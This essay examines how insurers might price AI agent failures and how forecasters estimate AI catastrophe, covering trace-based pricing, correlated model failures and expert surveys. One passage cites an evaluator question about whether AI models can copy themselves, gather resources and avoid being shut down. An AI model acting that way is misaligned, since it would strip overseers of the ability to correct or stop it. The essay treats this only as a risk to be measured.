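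Dividing the incident count by a measure of use can reverse the trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in companies' spending on frontier AI at over 300% in 2025. MIT's incident count grew by 48% that year, so incidents per dollar fell by more than 60%. This doesn't show that AI became safer, because spending is a poor measure of the number of tasks and many incidents have nothing to do with companies' systems. But an insurer that set premiums from the incident count alone could get the direction of the change in risk wrong.

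Incident data can be more useful for comparing severity than frequency. Eling found that the rate of physical harm in the OECD's data was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. If this rate is the share of recorded incidents that involved physical harm, it can be calculated without knowing how many systems are in use, but it doesn't show whether unsupervised systems have more incidents.

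### Trace-economic underwriting

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes *trace-economic underwriting*, a way to price insurance for agents before there are any claims. A trace is the log of what an agent did during a task, such as the files it read and the commands it ran. The insurer combines the trace with information about the customer, because deleting a table may be harmless in a test database but very expensive in a bank's live system.

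The method applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. The insurer can then use the agent's past traces as a reference class for its next task. Xu and colleagues don't think insurers can price a general-purpose agent this way, because its past tasks may have little in common with its next one.

The expected claim for a task is

$$L = p \times v \times (1-\rho) \times E\left[\min(\max(S - D, 0), C)\right]$$

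Here $p$ is the probability of a loss and $S$ is its size. The *deductible* $D$ is the part of the loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and the *limit* $C$ is the most the policy covers above the deductible. The customer also pays a share $\rho$ of the covered amount. The factor $v$, a discount for attribution, is close to 1 if the logs would clearly show that the agent caused the loss, and lower if the cause would be hard to prove.

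Suppose that $p$ is 2%, $v$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is 10%, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $1 million. If a failure would cost $400,000, the policy covers $350,000, and the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $350,000, or $5,040. If a failure would cost $5 million, 12.5 times as much, the expected claim less than triples, to $14,400, because the policy covers only $1 million.

To estimate $p$, software scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the logs would show the cause. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so reading a file scores zero. The software combines the scores into a trace risk $R$, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions, and converts it into a probability:

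$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aR + b)}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a company's live database to the new format. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The conversion scores 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. These scores give a trace risk of 0.29, which corresponds to a failure probability of 22% with the default values $a = 6$ and $b = -3$. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, before any deductible, limit or attribution discount.

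The premium in this example is $12,324, which includes 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Xu and colleagues estimate that average at about $18,300, which seems too low. If failures happen 22% of the time and cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, and their average loss must be at least $29,200. The premium would then be at least $15,600.

The bigger problem is that the 22% failure probability depends on the choice of $b$. If $b$ were −5 instead of −3, the same trace would have a failure probability of 3.7% and an expected loss of about $1,080, but the ranking of traces from safest to riskiest would not change. An insurer could learn which value is right only from data on how often such tasks go wrong, and Xu and colleagues expect insurers to adjust $a$ and $b$ as those data arrive.

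### What the tests measured

The main test used 25,000 simulated tasks. For each task, the simulation drew a true failure probability and generated a noisy trace from it. Xu and colleagues compared each price with the true expected loss, which is the failure probability multiplied by the average loss for that type of task. The trace-based price was off by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a single price charged to every customer.

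The simulation contains none of the accidents that real customers would have, so this test doesn't validate the method against claims. The computer also generated the traces from the true risks, which guaranteed that the traces would be informative. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of risk was 0.948. The test therefore shows that the method works well if traces reveal that much about risk, but it doesn't show whether real traces do. The comparison may also put the single price at a disadvantage, because that price includes an allowance for extreme losses and the target does not.

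Real traces seem much less informative. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 logs from AI coding agents. A randomly chosen failure had a higher score than a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed coding task is also not the same as an insurance claim, because the agent may only have failed to fix a bug.

They also asked an expert to check the method's labels for 300 real traces, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels first, which probably made agreement more likely. The expert rated the explanation for the loss as fully satisfactory in 54% of cases and partly satisfactory in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports "label validity, but not magnitude". An expert can recognise that converting a live database is riskier than reading a file without knowing whether the conversion goes wrong one time in five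 or one time in 500.

Even accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Premiums that included 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases covered claims and administrative costs in only 24% of simulated periods. Including the full average raised this to 80%, but fewer customers would then find the insurance worth buying.

### Using public incidents to check the size of losses

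Xu and colleagues collected 31 public incidents to check whether their assumed losses were realistic. The smallest loss was $812, from a case about wrong information an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer. The largest was $2.3 billion, from the cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Another was the $460 million that Knight Capital lost in 2012 through faulty automated trading.

Most of these incidents did not involve AI agents, but they are still relevant to severity. Restoring a deleted database probably costs about the same whether an agent or an employee deleted it. The incidents are a poor guide to frequency, because agents may delete databases far more or less often than employees do. Xu and colleagues also chose the cases because their costs were known, and nobody knows how many similar systems ran without an accident. They therefore use the 31 incidents only to check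 the scale of losses.

Expensive accidents are more likely to become public, so the average loss across the 31 incidents would greatly overestimate the average claim. The incidents are better evidence that losses can range from hundreds of dollars to billions.

### A policy with a $1 million limit

An insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty about size by setting a limit. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, and each customer has at most one loss a year. Customers keep no further share and attribution is never in doubt. The average payout per claim is

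$$E[\text{payout}] = \int_{D}^{D+C} P(S > x)\,dx$$

Here the integral stops at $1.05 million, so it doesn't matter how far losses go beyond that amount. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100,000, and the insurer doesn't know whether the exponent is 1.5 or 1.2. It also doesn't know whether 0.5% or 5% of customers will have a loss each year.

| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.2 |
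|---|---|---|
| Customer's average loss | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Insurer's average payout per claim | $188,000 | $238,000 |
| Yearly payout with 5 claims | $0.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly payout with 50 claims | $9.4 million | $11.9 million |

The choice of exponent changes the customer's average loss by a factor of two but the insurer's average payout by only 26%. The number of claims changes the yearly payout by a factor of ten, so it is now the main unknown.

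The insurer would learn quickly which claim rate is closer to the true one. If the true rate is 0.5%, then by the method used earlier for comparing probabilities, about a month of claims data would on average favour 0.5% over 5% by 20 to 1. This is a good reason to start with a low limit, which keeps losses affordable while the insurer finds out.

But distinguishing 0.5% from 1% would take about two years. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would mean six doublings in that time. They conclude that the usual approach of starting with limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate won't work for agents. That seems too pessimistic if the insurer's estimate of the claim rate is far off, because the error would show up before the agents had changed much. It is more convincing if the estimate is off by a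 factor of two, because the insurer's customers would be using different agents by the time it had enough data.

### When one failure affects many customers

The limit applies to each claim, so it doesn't protect the insurer from a failure that causes hundreds of claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments. If 600 of the insurer's 1,000 customers use the same model, a faulty update could make all 600 customers' agents damage records on the same day.

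If the average payout is about $200,000 and 2% of customers claim in an ordinary year, the insurer pays 20 claims, or $4 million. After the faulty update it pays 600 claims, or $120 million, rising to $600 million if every loss reaches the limit. The number of claims now depends mainly on whether one event happens, and its severity depends on how many customers it affects.

The insurer can learn almost nothing from ordinary claims about how likely such an event is and, as with company A, years without the event are only weak evidence that it is unlikely.

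Selling more policies doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average payout per policy approaches

$$q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

where $q$ is the probability of a shared failure, $\mu_1$ is the average payout per policy in a year with one, and $\mu_0$ is the average in a year without. Suppose that $q$ is 1%. In the example, $\mu_1$ is $120,000 and $\mu_0$ is $4,000. The standard deviation is about $11,500, more than twice the expected payout of $5,160 per policy. Without the shared failure, it would be about $890 with 1,000 policies and $90 with 100,000. They also prove that if an insurer has less than $\mu_1$ available per policy, its chance of running out of money stays at about $q$ or higher, however many policies it sells.

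### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers can exclude shared failures from the policy. Trout and colleagues recommend doing this for now with losses that start with a failure at an AI model supplier. An exclusion would make the $1 million policy much easier to price, but customers would have no cover for a failure they can do little to prevent.

Most insurers haven't explicitly chosen whether to cover AI agents. Trout and colleagues say that the great majority of the risk from agents is in *silent coverage*, which means existing policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. For example, a company whose agent deletes a client's data might claim on its professional liability policy, even though the insurer never considered agents when setting the premium. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions. Others offer policies that explicitly cover AI, but Trout and colleagues describe these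 policies as early and inconsistent.

Trout and co-authors believe that companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and catastrophe models. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from this market growing, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They may be right about the demand, since they cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for frontier AI. But those leaders may not be willing to pay a premium high enough to cover a failure that affects many policyholders at once.

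Eling is more cautious. Homeland Security Newswire reports that he considers some risks manageable, such as operational errors with a clear cause and a limited loss. He thinks failures are much harder to insure when they affect many organisations at once or when responsibility is unclear. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

Explicit AI policies would also produce better data than incident databases do, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage or require insurers to report the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. If insurers also reported the number of claims, outsiders could calculate a claim rate. In the meantime, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use agents' scores on performance tests when setting prices. These scores could help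 rank customers by risk, but as with the trace scores, insurers would need claims data to turn a ranking into a probability.

### Estimating the loss from a stipulated event

An insurer that can't estimate the probability of a shared failure can still estimate what a particular one would cost. The US terrorism insurance programme requires such estimates. Carpenter and colleagues reprint a request from its 2024 data call that describes a caesium bomb and specifies nearly everything that determines the physical damage. In the scenario, the bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023. A wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast.

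The programme asked insurers to include property damage, lost business income and workers' compensation claims, and told them to assume medical costs for every employee in the contaminated area. The date had already passed, so insurers could presumably use the policies in force that day. They could then calculate the loss without the event's probability, as a hurricane model does for a single storm.

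A similar request for AI could specify that an update to a named model makes agents damage customer records for three hours before the provider withdraws it. Suppose the update affects 600 of the insurer's customers, and 30% of them have no recent backup and lose $2 million each, while the rest lose $120,000 each. With the deductible and limit from the earlier example, the insurer pays 180 claims of $1 million and 420 claims of $70,000, or about $209 million in total.

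The insurer could check several of these inputs without waiting for the failure. It could ask customers which model they use and whether they have backups, and estimate repair costs from past outages. If it doesn't know which customers use the model, it can't estimate even the severity of the losses. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers start tracking which models their customers use.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that, for frontier AI, one team write scenarios and another price them. Their proposal extends the terrorism exercise by asking for probabilities as well as losses. Decision-makers would combine the estimates into summary statistics, and the teams would repeat the process regularly, using each round to inform the next.

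One mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves some events from the third group into the second. Under the model's assumptions, this gives better estimates than relying only on past events, which would leave out every catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

The model also supports keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent. In practice, someone who has spent weeks making a scenario convincing is likely to overestimate its probability. Each added detail can make a scenario more believable even though it makes the scenario less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters could give a low probability to a scenario whose steps seem implausible.

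The details make the loss easier to calculate, but the probability of a bomb on that exact corner at exactly 11 a.m. is practically zero. To give a useful probability, an underwriter has to decide what wider group of events the scenario represents, such as any radioactive bomb in a large American city. Two underwriters could agree on all the facts and still give very different probabilities because they chose different groups. The scenario writers could prevent this by defining the group themselves, but the underwriters would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

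## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, has collected judgements of this kind since 2022. That year it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes, and tried to persuade each other. They included 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions about the near future (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

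The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. A fall from eight billion people to below 5,000 by 2100 would have to pass the 10% mark, so extinction is also a catastrophe. Dividing a forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe therefore gives the chance that a catastrophe would be severe enough to leave almost nobody alive.

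### Severity implied by the 2022 forecasts

The medians below come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They summarize forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts (29 for extinction).

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
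| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Implied severity, 2030 | 1% | 6% | 5.7 |
| Implied severity, 2050 | 4% | 22% | 5.4 |
| Implied severity, 2100 | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

For 2100, the two groups' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, but their estimates of its severity differ by a factor of only 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in probability accounts for about 84% of their disagreement over extinction. The split is different for the earlier dates, and for 2050 probability and severity each account for about half of the disagreement.

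Many of the arguments that Hadshar collects from the teams' written reasons concern either the probability of a catastrophe or its severity, but not both. Whether anyone will build sufficiently advanced AI by a given date mainly affects the probability, while the difficulty of killing everyone affects the severity. On that difficulty, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote villages.

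Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). These forecasts imply an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear catastrophe. Which risk superforecasters ranked higher therefore depended on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction.

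However, the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction probabilities of 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which imply a severity of 5%, but the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%. The severities in the table could be wrong in the same way, and calculating the error would require the individual answers.

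The medians also depend on who took part and how the institute asked. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also noted that members of the public in a separate survey gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected tournament participants less. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change a forecast by a factor of a thousand, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

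Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

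### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters thought a harm of this size slightly more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they had thought a catastrophe much less likely.

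The two thresholds differ greatly. An AI failure that killed 50 people would meet the other threshold, but a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would not, even though its cost would be fifty times California's threshold.

LEAP also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

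| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are below the 12% for 2100 from the 2022 tournament, but that doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP surveys different experts and its forecasts depend on the speed of progress.

If the experts' overall forecast for 2050 is between 1% and 5%, dividing it by 62% gives a 2% to 8% chance that a world with a smaller AI disaster by 2050 also has a catastrophe. This is again a ratio of medians. When the institute calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, it avoided this problem by working out each respondent's ratio first. The median share among experts was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

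Much of the difference between surveys comes from how they define a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations continue their existing practices. Its definition of a catastrophe includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be less than a 15% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe from any of them. These forecasts are therefore much easier to test than the institute's forecasts, although people may disagree about whether democratic norms have collapsed.

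### What could test each number

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

| Forecast | What could test it | What the test would leave open |
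|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses of $25 billion or $31 billion in 2026 | The FBI's total for the year | Whether an error came from the number of crimes or their average cost |
| 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 | Whether one happens | How large the damage would be, unless one happens |
| 2% or 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | Whether one happens | Nearly everything, if none happens |
| 3% chance of extinction by 2100 (2022 tournament) | Nothing that anyone could record as a success | Both probability and severity |

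The cybercrime and catastrophe forecasts are also conditional on slow or rapid AI progress, so someone has to decide which occurred before checking them. If progress falls between the two, the outcome does not directly test the forecasts for either case.

The harm event should provide evidence within a few years. Forecasters thought that if it happens, there is a one in four chance it happens by 2031, which implies an overall probability of roughly 16% to 18% by then. Its death toll would also be a first data point on severity, but a poor guide to a catastrophe, because going from 50 deaths to 800 million means extrapolating by a factor of 16 million. If deaths followed a Pareto distribution, one in 4,000 of the events that passed 50 deaths would also pass 800 million with an exponent of 0.5, and one in 16 million would with an exponent of 1.0. These two exponents came from different parts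 of the same cyber loss data.

Both answers are far below the experts' 2% to 8%, which suggests that the experts aren't extrapolating from ordinary accidents. They may be thinking of AI systems that don't exist yet. titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend in past deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe only current technology.

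### Waiting for a catastrophe

Even 78 years without an AI catastrophe would barely separate the two groups in the 2022 tournament.

| If no AI catastrophe happens by | Probability under the superforecasters' median | Probability under the experts' median | Likelihood ratio for the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99.99% | 99.65% | 1.003 |
| 2050 | 99.27% | 95% | 1.045 |
| 2100 | 97.87% | 88% | 1.11 |

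If no catastrophe occurs by 2100, someone who gave both groups' forecasts equal weight in 2022 should then assign a probability of 53% to the superforecasters' figure. If every later period of 78 years carried the same risk, the odds would reach 20 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters after 28 periods without a catastrophe, or about 2,200 years. A catastrophe by 2100 would make the odds 5.6 to 1 in favour of the experts.

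Forecasts of extinction are even harder to evaluate than forecasts of other catastrophes, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Anyone who checks will find that extinction hasn't happened, whatever its probability was. The Brier score is then no longer proper, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% would still get the best score by forecasting zero. The rule of three, which bounds an event's probability using the number of trials without one, also fails because observers could only ever record trials without extinction.

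Severity estimates have the same problem. To check whether 18% or 25% of catastrophes end in extinction, an evaluator would need to observe a set of catastrophes, but could observe only those with survivors. The observed share would be 0% whatever the true share was.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They accept that arguments about existential risk are somewhat speculative, since concrete evidence may come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and note that governments spend little on preparing for an alien invasion, which is also a speculative risk.

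Their objection applies to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events, except in purely physical systems. An astronomer can forecast an asteroid's path from well-tested laws even if no similar asteroid has ever hit the Earth, and an insurer can count past storms. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no tested theory of how advanced AI and society will interact, so they rely on judgement. A figure such as 2.13% can look like a measurement when it is only the middle of a range of opinions. The essay's subtitle uses the term "pseudo-quantification" for this.

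People who run forecasting tournaments share some of this concern. Three months before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock nevertheless helped write up the tournament's results, which include an attempt to find such proxies.

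### Scoring the short-term questions

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that forecasters can earn trust by doing well on questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and using the results to decide how much weight to give each kind of forecaster on longer-range questions.

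The 2022 tournament provides a first test of this idea. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
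|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four outcomes favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

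The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both the AI and climate examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI.

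Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small and not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

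The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero, so a government could not use the most accurate participants to decide whether to believe a high or a low probability of catastrophe.

A moderate relationship is still possible, though a strong one seems unlikely. With at most 169 participants, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.15, and luck on 38 questions makes any real relationship look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

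### Does short-term skill carry over?

There are reasons to expect some skill at short-range forecasting to carry over to longer horizons. A forecaster who takes account of base rates and updates on new evidence should do better at any horizon. Practice may also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

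But the probabilities on the long-term questions are much smaller, and someone can be well calibrated at 20% without being able to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The tournament has resolved 38 questions of all kinds. Showing that someone can tell those two risks apart would take about 210 to 440 independent questions about rare events, by the method used earlier to compare probabilities of 1% and 2%.

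The short-term AI questions also test only part of a forecast of catastrophe, because benchmarks are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive but not about what it will do. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
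|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The comparison is rough because the second question did not define extinction in the same way or limit it to extinction caused by AI. But it suggests that a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their forecast about fourfold, which would still leave about four-fifths of the gap with the experts on a logarithmic scale. So superforecasters who were surprised by the benchmarks have a reason to raise their forecasts, but even perfect benchmark forecasts would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

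The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds, but answering one of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

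The interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) helps explain why. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected that outcome to add less than 0.01 percentage points. A no would lower their forecast only slightly, to about 0.09%, so neither answer would bring them near 20%.

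Other questions failed to favour either side because both expected the same result. The tournament has some better questions due in 2030, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one on the arrival of AGI, but it would not show which side was right about the chance of a catastrophe afterwards.

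### Making decisions without a reliable probability

Tetlock and two colleagues argued in reply to Taleb that a decision about precautions implies a probability even if nobody states it, which is another possible reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the interview, Karger says that debates about AI policy already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely say how large they think the risks are. If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they also can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

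But a decision usually requires only knowing whether the probability is above some threshold, as a commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter argues. Suppose that a safety rule costs $20 billion and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and that a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of a catastrophe is above

$$\frac{\$20 \text{ billion}}{0.1 \times \$100 \text{ trillion}} = 0.2\%$$

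The superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12% both exceed the threshold, so a government could adopt the rule without deciding which group to believe. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and the decision would depend on which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters much more for expensive policies than for cheap ones. The one-in-ten figure is also a guess, and a government would need some evidence for it.

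Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind these probabilities, but thinks that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available. He recommends that analysts use other ways of describing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

Numerical forecasts can also show where people disagree, even if none of them is accurate. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. However, their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. "Very bad outcome"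 and "existential catastrophe" are defined differently, but much of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous. This would have been hard to discover if both groups had only called the risk "high" or "low".
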